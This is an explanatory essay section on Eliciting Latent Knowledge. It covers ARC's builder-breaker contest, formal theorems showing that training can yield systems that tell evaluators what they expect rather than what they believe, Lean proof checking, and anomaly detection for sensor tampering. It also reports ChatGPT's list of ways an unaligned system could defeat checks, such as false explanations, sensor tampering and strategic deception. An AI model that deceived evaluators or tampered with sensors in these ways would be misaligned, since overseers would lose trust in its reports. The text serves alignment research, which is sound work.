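A breaker can also reject a good proposal. Some entrants proposed detecting a human simulator by checking whether another AI could reuse its parts to predict human behavior. A human simulator has to contain some description of how people think, so it should be easier to reuse for this than a direct translator. The breaker responded with a scrambled human simulator, which gives the same answers but has no reusable parts.

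The most extreme form of this counterexample relies on *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a cryptographic technique for rewriting a program so that someone reading its code learns almost nothing about how it works. The Alignment Research Center said only that many people considered such obfuscation plausible, but it thought simpler kinds of scrambling would defeat the proposals it had received.

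A commenter objected that the scrambled simulator would take an absurd amount of computation. One implementation from 2017 took 23.5 minutes to scramble a program that only checked whether 32 inputs were all true, and the scrambled program took up 11.6 gigabytes. A scrambled version of a standard encryption function would have taken about 272 years to run.

ARC replied that this kind of obfuscation, if it is possible at all, makes a program larger by a factor that depends only on the level of security. The breaker may assume that the direct translator is more complex than the human simulator by a large enough margin to outweigh any fixed factor. The commenter accepted that this was enough under the contest's rules, but still expected that other networks could read a real reporter in practice.

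The proposal might work on every model anyone ever trains and still fail ARC's standard. But if the necessary kind of scrambling turned out to be impossible, ARC would have rejected the proposal for no good reason.

ARC's case against using AI assistants to teach people what the predictor knows also assumes without proof that training the assistants could cost too much. Christiano and colleagues admit that someone might be able to show otherwise. This seems hard to do, though, because the breaker can answer "no" whenever the builder asks whether people could have discovered a particular fact.

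In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes how he handles counterexamples that seem too pessimistic. When every algorithm seems bound to fail, he may add an explicit assumption about the world and discard the counterexamples that violate it. An AI-written solution could likewise include the assumption that nobody can easily scramble a reporter. The reviewer would then know that the solution depends on this assumption, but would still have to decide whether to believe it.

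Wrongly rejecting a solution is probably less dangerous than wrongly accepting one. ARC's rules favor rejection because the builder must answer every possible scenario, even an unlikely one.

If a proposal survives, people learn directly only that these particular breakers found no counterexample, and a single one they missed would refute it. At best, Christiano expects this method to produce convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure story, rather than a proof of safety. Experiments could still reveal a problem after that. He and his colleagues wrote that a strategy that survives on paper is ready for people to start testing.

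Those years may not be available under the bootstrapping argument. The early AI systems might write a proposal in a day, but people would have to attack it for a long time before its survival was good evidence for it, unless AI systems could also do much of the attacking. The number of failed attacks also matters less than who made them. A hundred people who try variations on the same counterexample provide little more evidence than one person who tries it carefully.

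### ChatGPT as builder and breaker

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth argues that people who don't understand a problem are bad at getting others to solve it. He compares them to a client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent. The client doesn't know enough to see that this is impossible. A less scrupulous expert could hand over something worthless, and the client might be satisfied.

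Wentworth says trial and error won't help, because people can't fix failures they don't notice. His main advice to anyone who hopes to delegate alignment research to AI is to get better at doing the research themselves.

One commenter replied that people can already delegate the parts of the work they know how to check, and gave ELK as an example. The commenter pasted about eight paragraphs describing the problem into ChatGPT and asked for solutions. ChatGPT suggested training the SmartVault's AI to explain its actions and comparing the explanations with the sensor data. It also suggested testing the sensors in controlled situations and using counterfactual reasoning to find situations in which the AI might have an incentive to tamper with them.

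The commenter then asked how an unaligned system might defeat these measures. ChatGPT listed false explanations, sensor tampering, inputs designed to fool the checks, and strategic deception. The commenter did not claim any of this was new, but said that if the ELK contest had still been running, ARC could have judged these proposals as it judged those written by people. Another reader thought the exchange illustrated Wentworth's point.

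ChatGPT's answers would not have done well under ARC's rules. If developers train an AI to give explanations that people accept, it can learn to give whatever explanation a person would expect, much as the human simulator does. Comparing explanations with sensor data does not help when someone has tampered with the sensors. The attacks also fell short because they named types of failure without describing a predictor, a bad reporter, or a reason training would produce that reporter.

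The commenter was right that people can judge a proposal the same way no matter who wrote it. But the problems with ChatGPT's answers are obvious mainly to someone who knows the ELK literature. To anyone else, the answers could look like a sensible discussion of the problem, which is what worried Wentworth.

The commenter also suggested that people who can't yet verify that an AI system is aligned might at least be able to verify proposed verification methods. Wentworth answered that the client in the sketch could make the same argument about lines and colors, but would do better to pick up a pen and draw some lines.

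A later review of Wentworth's post gave more weight to the idea that checking is easier than inventing. The reviewer argued that if it weren't, someone who had solved alignment would be no better at convincing people than someone who hadn't. That is a good reason to think people can recognize some correct ideas, but it doesn't show that they could do so reliably or in time. The reviewer also worried that a reckless AI company could ask its own AI about alignment and go ahead with an overconfident plan.

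ChatGPT in early 2023 was far weaker than today's systems, so its answers are a poor guide to what AI could produce now. No well-known AI-written ELK proposals or counterexamples seem to exist from 2025 or 2026, and ARC stopped accepting entries in February 2022. Human judges have therefore had little public practice at applying the builder–breaker game to strong AI-written proposals.

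## Checking a formal statement and its proof

The judges of the ELK contest read proposals in ordinary language and had to follow every step themselves. If an AI system instead writes its solution as a formal theorem and proof, a computer can check the proof. People still have to decide whether the theorem is the one they wanted, which can be hard.

### What a proof checker guarantees

The best-known proof checker is Lean. An author writes the definitions, theorem and proof in Lean's language, where each expression has one exact meaning. A small program at Lean's core accepts a step of the proof only if it follows, by fixed rules of logic, from the definitions, a few standard axioms or something already proved. The program applies the same rules regardless of who wrote the proof or how long it is.

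An author could still assume the hard part of a proof, because Lean lets them mark an unfinished step with a placeholder or add axioms. But Lean can list every placeholder and axiom that a theorem depends on, so a reviewer can quickly rule this out. If nothing on the list is suspicious, the reviewer doesn't need to look for mistakes in the proof, although a bug in Lean's core could in principle let a false proof through.

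AI systems now write proofs that people would struggle to check by hand. On the same day in November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about a formula called the permanent. The permanent of a square table of numbers is a sum of products of its entries. The determinant is the same sum with some plus signs changed to minus signs, and computers can calculate it quickly even for large tables. According to the conjecture, no similarly fast method exists for the permanent.

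*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, gives the bound from Anthropic's proof. For an *n* × *n* table, the number of additions and multiplications must grow at least as fast as exp(*c* (log *n*)^(4/3)) for some positive constant *c*, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*. According to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Anthropic's 70-page paper has 73,000 lines of accompanying Lean and OpenAI's has 440,000. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that an AI proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis from the same month runs to 17.4 million lines.

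Lean can confirm a proof before anyone understands it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that this proof had a Lean certificate, though some of the other results did not, and that people had understood almost none of the results. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. The claims she needed about one central construction were scattered through the text, so she asked an OpenAI model to gather them.

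Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, describes a similar experience with an AI proof of a theorem that Yuen's 2016 paper had left open. Yuen presumed the proof was correct because it reportedly had a Lean version, but expected to need some time to digest it.

A Lean proof could likewise settle the central theorem of an AI-written ELK paper, even if nobody can follow the argument.

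### What the reader still has to check

As 新智元 points out, Lean can't check that the theorem in the code is the one in the paper. An author may have dropped a condition or changed a definition. Even VP ≠ VNP has to be stated carefully. In number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A statement that the permanent is hard in every number system would therefore be false, and both proofs exclude these systems. Specialists know about this exception because they have studied the conjecture for almost fifty years.

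An AI system has already proved a formal statement that was easier than the intended one. In late 2025 Aristotle, built by the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for problem 124 on a well-known list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem is whether one can write every large enough whole number as a sum of powers of given bases, using each power at most once, if the fractions 1/(base − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7, for example, meet this condition because 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 add up to exactly 1.

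The version that Aristotle proved allows the zeroth power of each base, which is 1, so the available numbers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. No number on this list is more than one larger than the sum of those before it, so by a known criterion, every whole number can be made by adding numbers from the list. The version that Erdős and three co-authors posed in 1996 doesn't allow the 1s, so the list starts at 3 and this argument fails. Erdős had stated the problem less carefully elsewhere, and the formal statement followed that easier wording. The proof was correct, but it didn't settle the harder 1996 version.

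People noticed the difference because they could look up the 1996 paper. With a formal definition of "knows", there may be nothing to look up. The fictional ELK paper defined a predictor as knowing a fact if one of its variables represents the fact and affects the forecast. To write this in Lean, the author has to choose between two meanings:

- The variable affects the forecast in the situation at hand.
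- The variable affects the forecast in at least one situation.

Suppose a robber rigs the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond. The camera will show a diamond whatever the robber does next, so the theft no longer affects the forecast. Under the narrower definition, the predictor doesn't know about the theft, even if it has worked out that the theft will happen. A reporter that says the diamond is safe therefore counts as honest under this definition, but dishonest under the broader one. Lean would accept a correct proof about either definition, and the two theorems would read the same in ordinary English.

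A formal theorem can also be vacuously true because its assumptions contradict each other. Suppose the author assumes on one page that people can label every question correctly, and on another that some questions are too hard for people to label. No predictor satisfies both assumptions, so *P* is empty. Any claim about every predictor in *P* is then true, so Lean will accept the theorem.

A reviewer can guard against this by asking for two more proofs. One should show that a reasonably realistic predictor meets all the assumptions. The other should show that a strategy already known to fail, such as training only on easy labels, also fails under the paper's definitions. If the definitions count that strategy as a success, they are flawed. The AI system can write these proofs too, and their statements should be much simpler than the main theorem.

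### A formal version of ELK

Friedl and colleagues have written the most detailed formal treatment of ELK, so their paper is a good test of what reviewers can do with a formal treatment. Their networks of causes and effects, called *causal influence diagrams*, contain three kinds of variable. Chance variables describe the world, a decision variable represents the AI system's answer, and a utility variable represents the reward in training. An arrow from a variable into the decision means the system has that variable's value when it answers.

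In Friedl and colleagues' main example, an AI system reads weather reports that give the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. These measurements are *observable* for the system because arrows in the diagram lead from them to its answer. Whether the sun was shining is *latent* because it isn't in the reports, though the system may be able to infer it. The same variable can be latent for one observer and observable for another. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its existence before Johann Galle first saw it through a telescope in 1846. The telescope adds an arrow from Neptune to Galle's decision, which makes Neptune observable for him.

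The "latent" in ELK means hidden from the person who asks. If the developers don't know whether the sun was shining, they can't reward an answer for being right about it, so the diagram has no arrow from the sunshine to the reward. They can only reward answers that an *evaluator* judges to be right.

An honest answer is the one that the system's own model makes most probable, but it may not be *truthful*, meaning correct. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest but wrong call. A system is *robustly capable* if it gives the answers that earn the most reward no matter how circumstances change. For example, if a wind gauge jams and always shows no wind, a robustly capable weather system that is rewarded for being right about the wind stops relying on the gauge.

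Finally, an *evaluation simulator* gives whatever answer the evaluator believes is true. It generalizes ARC's human simulator, because the evaluator can be an AI-assisted team or a separate program as well as a person.

### The two theorems

Friedl and colleagues prove one theorem about training in which the evaluator makes mistakes, and another about training in which it makes none.

According to the **mistakes theorem**, if the evaluator makes *learnable* mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if, given what the system observes in some training situation, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the best way to answer depends on the circumstances and the answer doesn't influence the facts that determine its reward.

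The **impossibility theorem** is the earlier result about an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make one elsewhere. In the terms just defined, a strategy may produce the evaluation simulator if it rewards agreement with the evaluator's best guess and is indifferent between all systems that are robustly capable in training.

One of their examples is a system that judges whether code is correct, with a human engineer as the evaluator. The following numbers are invented. The system sees 1,000 programs in training and gets one point whenever its verdict matches the engineer's. We assume it can always tell whether a program is really correct.

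| Training | Points for an honest system | Points for an evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer judges all 1,000 programs correctly | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The engineer judges 950 correctly but approves 45 of the 50 that have a timing bug | 955 | 995 |
| The engineer misjudges a random 10% of all programs | about 900 | about 900 |

The mistakes theorem applies to the middle row. On a program with a timing bug, the honest verdict is "faulty", but the engineer will agree with it only one time in ten. The system earns more by saying "correct", so a robustly capable system says "correct". This is dishonest only if the system doesn't believe its own answer. To show that it doesn't, Friedl and colleagues use Richens and Everitt's theorem that a system that does well under every change of circumstances must have an accurate model of its environment. With an accurate model, the system believes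 that the program is faulty.

The mistakes in the bottom row can't be learned. The engineer is still right 90% of the time on every kind of program, so the engineer's most likely verdict is always the true one. The simulator and the honest system therefore give the same answers and lose the same points.

The impossibility theorem is about the top row. An honest system and an evaluation simulator both get a perfect score, so a strategy that could produce any system with a perfect score could produce either. Suppose developers then use the system on 1,000 new programs, 100 of which contain a subtle bug that the engineer would miss. The honest system reports all 100, and the simulator reports none. The general proof likewise compares a reward for being right with a reward for agreeing with the evaluator, shows that they favor the same behavior throughout training, and then picks a situation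 where they favor different behavior.

### Reviewing the proofs

Both proofs are short enough to check by hand, and the proof of the mistakes theorem has a gap. To show that the system doesn't believe its answer, Friedl and colleagues cite another of their theorems, that a capable enough system's best guesses are always correct. That theorem assumes that what the system observes determines the truth, but the mistakes theorem doesn't. The assumption holds in the code example, where the system can read the whole program, but fails for the football referee, whose linesmen are sometimes wrong.

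The gap looks easy to repair. In proving the cited theorem, Friedl and colleagues first show that a very capable system's probabilities are close to the true ones, and this step doesn't need the extra assumption. If "faulty" is more probable than "correct" given what the system observes, a system with nearly accurate probabilities will also rate it as more probable, which is all the mistakes theorem needs.

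The system has to be capable in all circumstances, not just in training. A system that had only learned to do well in training might believe that the engineer never makes mistakes. It would then approve the programs with timing bugs because it thought they were correct. Its wrong answers would still be honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition.

The proof of the impossibility theorem has a smaller problem. It uses a lemma about goals that lead to very different results outside training, but its only evidence of such a difference is a single mistake by the evaluator. If the engineer misses one bug in a million programs, copying the engineer's judgments works almost as well as being right. The theorem still holds, because a system that gives even one answer it doesn't believe is not honest.

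Lean would reject both steps as written, so an author who formalized the paper would have to repair them. This check is useful because human readers can easily miss an assumption that a cited theorem needs. But the bigger questions about this paper are about what its theorems cover, and a proof checker can't help with those.

### What the theorems cover

Friedl and colleagues leave out ontology mismatch, which was much of the reason ARC was pessimistic. When the model has a variable for everything people ask about, a preference for simple reporters might be enough to produce the direct translator.

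The impossibility theorem relies mainly on the assumption that training is indifferent, meaning that a strategy could produce any system with a perfect training score. If the evaluation simulator has a perfect score, the conclusion then follows almost immediately. In the abstract, Friedl and colleagues state the result more broadly, as ruling out every feedback-based strategy that depends only on behavior and is certain to produce an honest system. But a learning algorithm may have a built-in bias toward some ways of answering, even when guided only by labelled behavior. If that bias always favored honesty, the algorithm would produce an honest system every time.

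The formal definition of indifference partly deals with this. A strategy counts as indifferent between two systems if it could produce either one *for all the developers know*. So the theorem limits what developers can guarantee while they don't know their algorithm's preferences. It doesn't apply to developers who have learned those preferences, or who have changed the algorithm to prefer honest reporters.

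The theorem also does not rule out strategies that look inside the model. Its framework defines a system only as a rule that assigns a way of answering to each set of circumstances, with no layers or internal computations to inspect. Proving or disproving an AI-written solution that penalized reporters for reading late variables would therefore require a richer framework.

A reviewer might question the definition of honesty too. Under it, a reporter that thinks there is a 51% chance the diamond is safe is honest if it answers "safe", although most owners would want to hear about the other 49%. Friedl and colleagues explain that one could instead read the question as asking for the probability, which would require changing the definition.

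### Comparison with ARC's informal argument

Christiano and colleagues remarked in 2021 that labelling mistakes favor the human simulator and that perfect labels don't rule it out. Both theorems have close counterparts in these remarks, which already contained the main ideas of the 2026 paper.

The formal version corrects the remark about mistakes. As the table shows, random mistakes give the simulator no advantage on average. It gains only if the evaluator is wrong more often than right on some kind of question that the system can recognize. For anyone who collects labels, finding those kinds of questions therefore matters more than reducing occasional mistakes. Christiano and colleagues came close to this point in an appendix, where they wrote that any *systematic* error could favor the simulator.

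Formalization also made the argument more general. ARC described one scenario, in which a predictor and a human both reason with Bayes nets. The impossibility theorem covers any evaluator that would ever make a mistake, so a reviewer doesn't have to construct a new simulator each time someone proposes a better-informed evaluator. Anyone writing a new proposal can also see from the indifference assumption what to change.

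However, the informal argument let Christiano and colleagues go further into the hard part of the problem. Starting from it, they asked which reporter would be simpler or faster when the predictor's concepts are alien. A formal version would have required them to decide first how to represent an alien concept.

### A theorem about translating concepts

Wentworth and David Lorell published theorems in 2025 that address translation between different sets of concepts. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about what they can observe but use different hidden variables to explain it, and ask when one agent's variable must be a function of the other's, so that anyone who knew the second could work out the first. Applied to ELK, one agent would be a person and the other the predictor.

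In its simplest form, their answer has two conditions. Divide the observations into two parts.

1. The predictor's variables account for everything the two parts have in common, so that the parts are independent of each other once these variables are known.
2. The human concept can be read off from either part alone.

If both conditions hold, the predictor's variables determine the human concept. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both a *natural latent*. Their theorems also apply when the conditions hold only approximately, but the translation is then approximate too.

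The exact version has a short proof. Once the values of the predictor's variables are fixed, the two parts of the observations are independent. A person can work out the concept from either part and get the same result. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so the predictor's variables determine the human concept.

For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and someone tosses it 2,000 times. A person thinks of it as a "heads coin" or a "tails coin", and can tell which from either the first thousand tosses or the last thousand alone. A predictor might use a completely different description of the coin. But if that description accounts for everything the two batches have in common, it must determine almost exactly whether this is a heads coin.

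This is encouraging because it gives a reason why even a strange predictor might contain some ordinary human concepts. But a reviewer would have to check whether the conditions hold where ELK is difficult, and the second seems not to. It requires that people can read the concept off part of what they observe. When someone has tampered with the camera, people can't tell from any of the footage whether the diamond is there, which is why they need a reporter.

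Applying the theorem to clear cases and then using the same translation on tampered ones requires a further assumption about how the predictor works. The theorem also proves only that a translation exists. That translation may be very complicated, and training might still produce a human simulator instead.

### Judging a definition

Christiano and colleagues relied on human judgment to decide what a model knows, but they listed signs that it knows one answer is better than another. Besides the signs already described, the question should have a clear subject in the real world, and the two answers should be very different. The fact should have visible effects that people roughly understand. The model's output on this particular input should also score much better than it would have if the other answer had been true.

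The rigged camera example shows why Christiano and colleagues called these signs evidence and not a definition. The footage is the same whether or not the robber takes the diamond, so the predictor's forecast would score just as well if the diamond were still there. The last sign is therefore missing, even if the predictor has calculated every detail of the theft. Christiano and colleagues said that none of the signs is necessary, so a reviewer has to decide whether the predictor still counts as knowing about the theft.

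They also discussed what an honest answer would be when the predictor lacks the human concept, the question Friedl and colleagues left open. In one example, an AI thinks only in terms of constantly changing physical fields, and a person asks it whether this is the same chair as a minute ago. They think the AI should say yes, because that explains why the chair looks the same. If someone had secretly swapped the chair for a copy, the explanation would be different, and "yes" would be wrong. This suggests defining honesty by whether an answer gives the right kind of explanation for what people see. Nobody seems to have turned the suggestion into a definition that a proof checker could use.

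A more optimistic view is that people don't have to judge a whole solution, because they can agree on a good formalization first and leave the rest to Lean. A definition is usually much shorter than a proof, and people can test it on cases such as the chair and the rigged camera before seeing any solution. Agreeing on the definition first also prevents the AI system from choosing one that suits its strategy. People can then use the same definition to judge a thousand AI-written proofs as easily as one.

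How much checking a proof helps depends on how much of the problem lies in formalizing the statement. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson discusses theorems about how a weak but trustworthy checker can force a powerful but untrustworthy system to prove its claims. These theorems apply only to statements that have already been formalized. Aaronson asks how to formalize the statement that an AI will be nice and do what its user wants, and suggests that doing so might be 90% of the problem.

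ELK requires less than that, since it only concerns honest answers to fairly clear questions. Cryptography may be a reasonable guide to the work. Before cryptographers could judge a cipher such as AES, they spent many years learning what kinds of attack a cipher must withstand. That probably took far more effort than designing AES. Specialists can now use this knowledge to reject a bad cipher fairly quickly, but they still have no proof that AES, which protects much of the world's data, is secure. People working on ELK have collected counterexamples for only about five years, so they probably have a much less complete sense of what a definition must handle.

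## Heuristic arguments: replacing the problem with measurable goals

Christiano and colleagues had suggested judging an answer by whether it correctly explains what people see, but they had no definition of an explanation. ARC has worked mostly on finding one since the ELK report. If researchers could define explanations mathematically, they might be able to check whether a predictor predicts that the diamond will be visible for the usual reason, without defining what it means for the predictor to "know" where the diamond is. The search has also produced smaller mathematical problems, and a computer can score attempts at some of them.

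### Between proof and interpretability

A *heuristic argument*, in ARC's sense, is a formal argument for an estimate that people can revise when someone points out something new. ARC wants such arguments because proofs about large networks are usually infeasible. For example, if a predictor simulates the world in physical detail, nobody expects to prove that it will forecast a diamond staying where it is, but it might still be possible to explain why it usually does.

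Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* also explain a network's behavior by its internal workings, but they usually want explanations that people can understand. ARC thinks a full explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network, so it wants a program that reads the explanation and calculates an estimate from it. ARC has described this as trying to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, which uses proofs to guarantee what a program does.

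### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a rule that mathematicians often use informally. When they know the probabilities of two events but nothing about how the events are related, they assume the events are independent and multiply the probabilities. Anyone can overturn this assumption later by pointing out a connection.

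Their main example is pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. There are 78,498 primes below one million, so a random number in this range has a 7.85% chance of being prime. If *x* and *x* + 2 were independent, both would be prime about 0.62% of the time, which gives roughly 6,160 pairs. But a prime *x* is almost always odd, which makes *x* + 2 odd too and doubles its chance of being prime. Similar arguments about divisibility by 3, 5 and so on bring the estimate partway back down. Together, these corrections raise the estimate by 32%, to about 8,140 pairs, compared with the true number of 8,169.

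For *x* and *x* + 1, the first estimate is also 6,160 pairs, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Until someone notices this, the same reasoning gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many pairs. Christiano, Neyman and Xu explain that these probabilities allow for chance but not for the possibility that someone will find a flaw in the argument. A reviewer therefore can't treat a heuristic argument that gives a probability of 1 as a proof.

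### Deductive circuit estimation

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) studies how a program could use such arguments. The program receives a circuit, which turns a string of bits into a 0 or a 1, and a list of arguments about the circuit. It estimates how often the circuit outputs 1 on random inputs. Neyman calls this *deductive circuit estimation* because the program reasons from the circuit's structure instead of trying many inputs.

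One of Neyman's small circuits amounts to two rules about four switches, which are each on or off at random. The circuit outputs 1 if both rules hold:

- A is on, B is on, or C is on.
- A is off, B is on, or D is on.

Each rule fails for only one of the eight settings of its three switches, so it holds 7/8 of the time. Without any arguments, the program treats the two rules as independent and estimates that both hold 49/64 of the time, or 76.6%.

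Suppose someone then points out that the first rule can fail only when A is off, and the second only when A is on. The rules therefore never fail together, so the estimate falls to 75%. This is the correct value because 12 of the 16 settings satisfy both rules. Someone else then points out that each rule can fail only when B is off, which would normally make them more likely to fail together. Neyman's method adds the effects of the two arguments, so the estimate returns to 76.6%.

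Both arguments are valid, but the second makes the estimate worse. Christiano, Neyman and Xu expect this to happen sometimes even with the best possible estimator. An AI system could therefore mislead people with valid arguments alone, if it happened to find those that move an estimate one way and miss those that move it back. On average, though, the arguments helped a great deal when Neyman tried the method on 10,000 random circuits with ten variables and five rules. The estimates explained 78% of the variation in the true probabilities.

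Neyman compares the task to checking a proof:

| | Proof checking | Deductive circuit estimation |
|---|---|---|
| The program receives | A formal statement and an alleged proof | A circuit and a list of arguments |
| It returns | Accept or reject | An estimate |
| Effect of further arguments | None, once there is a valid proof | Any of them may change the estimate |
| Requirements for the program | Accept proofs of all and only the statements that follow from the axioms | Still an open question |

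Neither program has to find the proof or the arguments itself. The main difference, shown in the last row, is that researchers haven't agreed on what a good estimator must do.

Even requirements that seem obvious can conflict. An estimate for a circuit should be the average of the estimates for the cases where its first input bit is 0 and where it is 1. If the arguments include a proof of some fact about the circuit, the estimates should be consistent with that fact. And because the estimate is a probability, it should lie between 0 and 1. Neyman proved that no fast program can meet all three requirements unless P = PP. Few computer scientists believe that P = PP, which would let computers quickly count the solutions to many very hard puzzles.

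Neyman found a fast program that meets the first two requirements, but considered its estimates somewhat arbitrary. If an AI system proved that its estimator met some list of requirements, people would still have to judge the list, just as they would have to judge a definition of "knows".

### Flagging cases that look normal for unusual reasons

In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Christiano explains how heuristic arguments might help with ELK:

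1. Collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera and nobody has tampered with anything.
2. Find an argument that explains, from the predictor's internal workings, why it forecasts a picture of a diamond in these cases.
3. When the predictor forecasts such a picture in a new case, check whether the same argument explains it. If not, flag the case.

Suppose the picture usually looks normal because the camera picks up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. A robber then swaps the diamond for a fake between two video frames. The picture stays the same, but the usual explanation no longer works because the atoms have changed. The picture now looks normal because the robber copied the diamond's appearance.

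In Neyman's numerical version, a circuit receives three numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and outputs 1 if the larger of *a* and *b* equals the larger of *b* and *c*. When it outputs 1, the reason is usually that *b* is the largest, as with 3, 7 and 5. It also outputs 1 for 7, 3 and 7, but only because *a* equals *c*. An estimator given only the argument about *b* should predict 1 with certainty in the first case and predict 0 in the second. The second case stands out because the circuit's output doesn't match the prediction.

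A flag provides less information than the honest reporter that ARC originally wanted, but it would be enough to reject plans that involve tampering. It also doesn't require training a model to answer questions, so it avoids the problem that training might produce a human simulator instead of a direct translator.

Even the usual explanation may include some tampering, since the predictor may assign it some probability in ordinary cases. Suppose the diamond looks safe 70% of the time because nobody tries to steal it, 29.8% because a guard stops the thief, 0.1% because an unusual lock holds, and 0.1% because of tampering. ARC proposes choosing a small allowance, say 0.15%, and flagging any case that depends on reasons rare enough to fit within it. This flags the tampering, but also the cases where the unusual lock holds.

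Christiano thought such false alarms would be manageable, but he was more worried about new defenses. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the original cases, a clever way of stopping a thief is as unfamiliar as tampering, so the program may flag both. He suggested adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the defense works, the camera and the plate both look normal because the diamond is there. If a robber fools both sensors, their normal readings no longer have that common cause. Christiano put the details aside until ARC had a better definition of an explanation.

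David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, doubts that anyone can draw this line. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi imagines a robber who attacks with a swarm of nanobots and an AI that honestly defends the diamond with a swarm of its own. It is hard to say whether the diamond then stays in the vault "for the usual reason". Matolcsi suspected that even a new type of drill could set off the alarm, while others at ARC expected false alarms only in stranger situations. They couldn't settle the disagreement because nobody had an algorithm to test.

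ARC also considered using the fact that tampering is fragile. If you delete half the steps of an honest plan, a thief may get the diamond, but the cameras will still agree. Deleting half the steps of a plan to tamper with the cameras may leave one showing the diamond and another showing an empty pedestal.

Matolcsi found this clever but described a counterexample. In it, the thief does the tampering, and the AI protects both the diamond and the cameras. Deleting half of the AI's steps leaves some cameras unprotected, so their pictures conflict and the honest plan looks dishonest. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledged the problem and had no solution.

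### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to a goal that is easier to measure, which *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, 2025) describes as estimating a network's average output more accurately than random sampling can with the same computation. For safety, the output would come from a *catastrophe detector*, a program that returns 1 if it classifies the network's action as catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The average is then the probability that the detector classifies an action as catastrophic, and developers could train the network to reduce it.

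Suppose this probability is one in a million and there is enough computing power for 10,000 runs. Random sampling then has a 99% chance of finding no catastrophes and giving an estimate of zero. It would almost certainly give the same estimate if the probability were one in a trillion.

Suppose an explanation of the network shows that a catastrophe requires two independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a thousand. The same 10,000 runs will contain about ten examples of each condition, enough to estimate each probability to within about a third. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of about one in a million, with a typical error of a little under half that. The expected squared error is nearly 500 times smaller than with plain sampling.

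The advantage grows quickly as events become rarer. In Neyman's example, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Plain sampling would need about 10<sup>18</sup> runs to find such an event, but about three million runs are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately.

A score can also expose a bad explanation. If the two conditions in the first example always occur together, the real probability of a catastrophe is one in a thousand, and 10,000 runs will probably include several catastrophes. For a small network, judges could run the network on a billion random inputs once and then compare any number of estimators with the result. They wouldn't need to understand the estimators or know who wrote them.

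This makes the goal well suited to AI agents doing research, which can try thousands of ideas and quickly learn which ones work. Anthropic has tested AI agents as researchers on a different task with clear scores, training models to avoid ten kinds of failure such as deception. The agents' methods improved the models' scores on safety benchmarks and did better than ideas from experienced researchers.

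The general goal was harder to state precisely. ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that every type of network has an estimator that is as accurate as sampling in the same running time, if it is given a suitable explanation. The explanation can be about as long as the list of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

In the first version of the conjecture, the explanation could just state the answer. ARC fixed this by asking about the network's average output in a randomly chosen context, so the explanation had to help with far more questions than it had room to answer individually.

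An estimator could also match sampling easily by sampling. ARC rules this out by requiring the estimator to be *mechanistic*, but has no formal definition of the term. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator never assumes that inputs it hasn't tried behave like those it has. Suppose its initial estimate of a circuit's average output is 0, and it then tries 100 of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible inputs and gets a 1 every time. Random sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should estimate 100/2<sup>*n*</sup> until someone gives it an argument that the other outputs are also 1.

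ARC insists on this because a network may behave well on every input anyone tries and badly on others. The estimate from 10,000 runs above was not fully mechanistic by that standard, because it sampled to measure each condition. So even if an AI system found an estimator with an excellent score, people might still have to judge whether it was the kind ARC wanted.

### Small networks and the no-coincidence principle

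By late 2025 ARC had an algorithm that competed with sampling on a geometric problem. The problem is to estimate what fraction of all directions in a high-dimensional space lie within 90 degrees of every one of several random directions. ARC also had an algorithm for simple networks with random parameters. It works out averages, variances and more complicated correlations for one layer, then uses these to estimate the same quantities for the next. In experiments it was competitive with sampling, and ARC had a sketch of a proof.

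*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by an ARC researcher, lists this algorithm among ARC's best results and reports that it runs more efficiently than sampling. But a network with random parameters hasn't learned anything. For trained networks, ARC had reported only partial progress, on two-layer networks in which the first layer is extremely wide and training changes only the second.

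Results on language models have been less encouraging. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes tests on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, with one to four layers. Matolcsi points out in *Low Probability Estimation* that ARC's method, which was loosely based on the presumption of independence, did worse than importance sampling, which draws extra inputs that are likely to cause the rare event and then corrects for the oversampling. ARC and its critic agree about which method did better, which shows an advantage of measurable goals.

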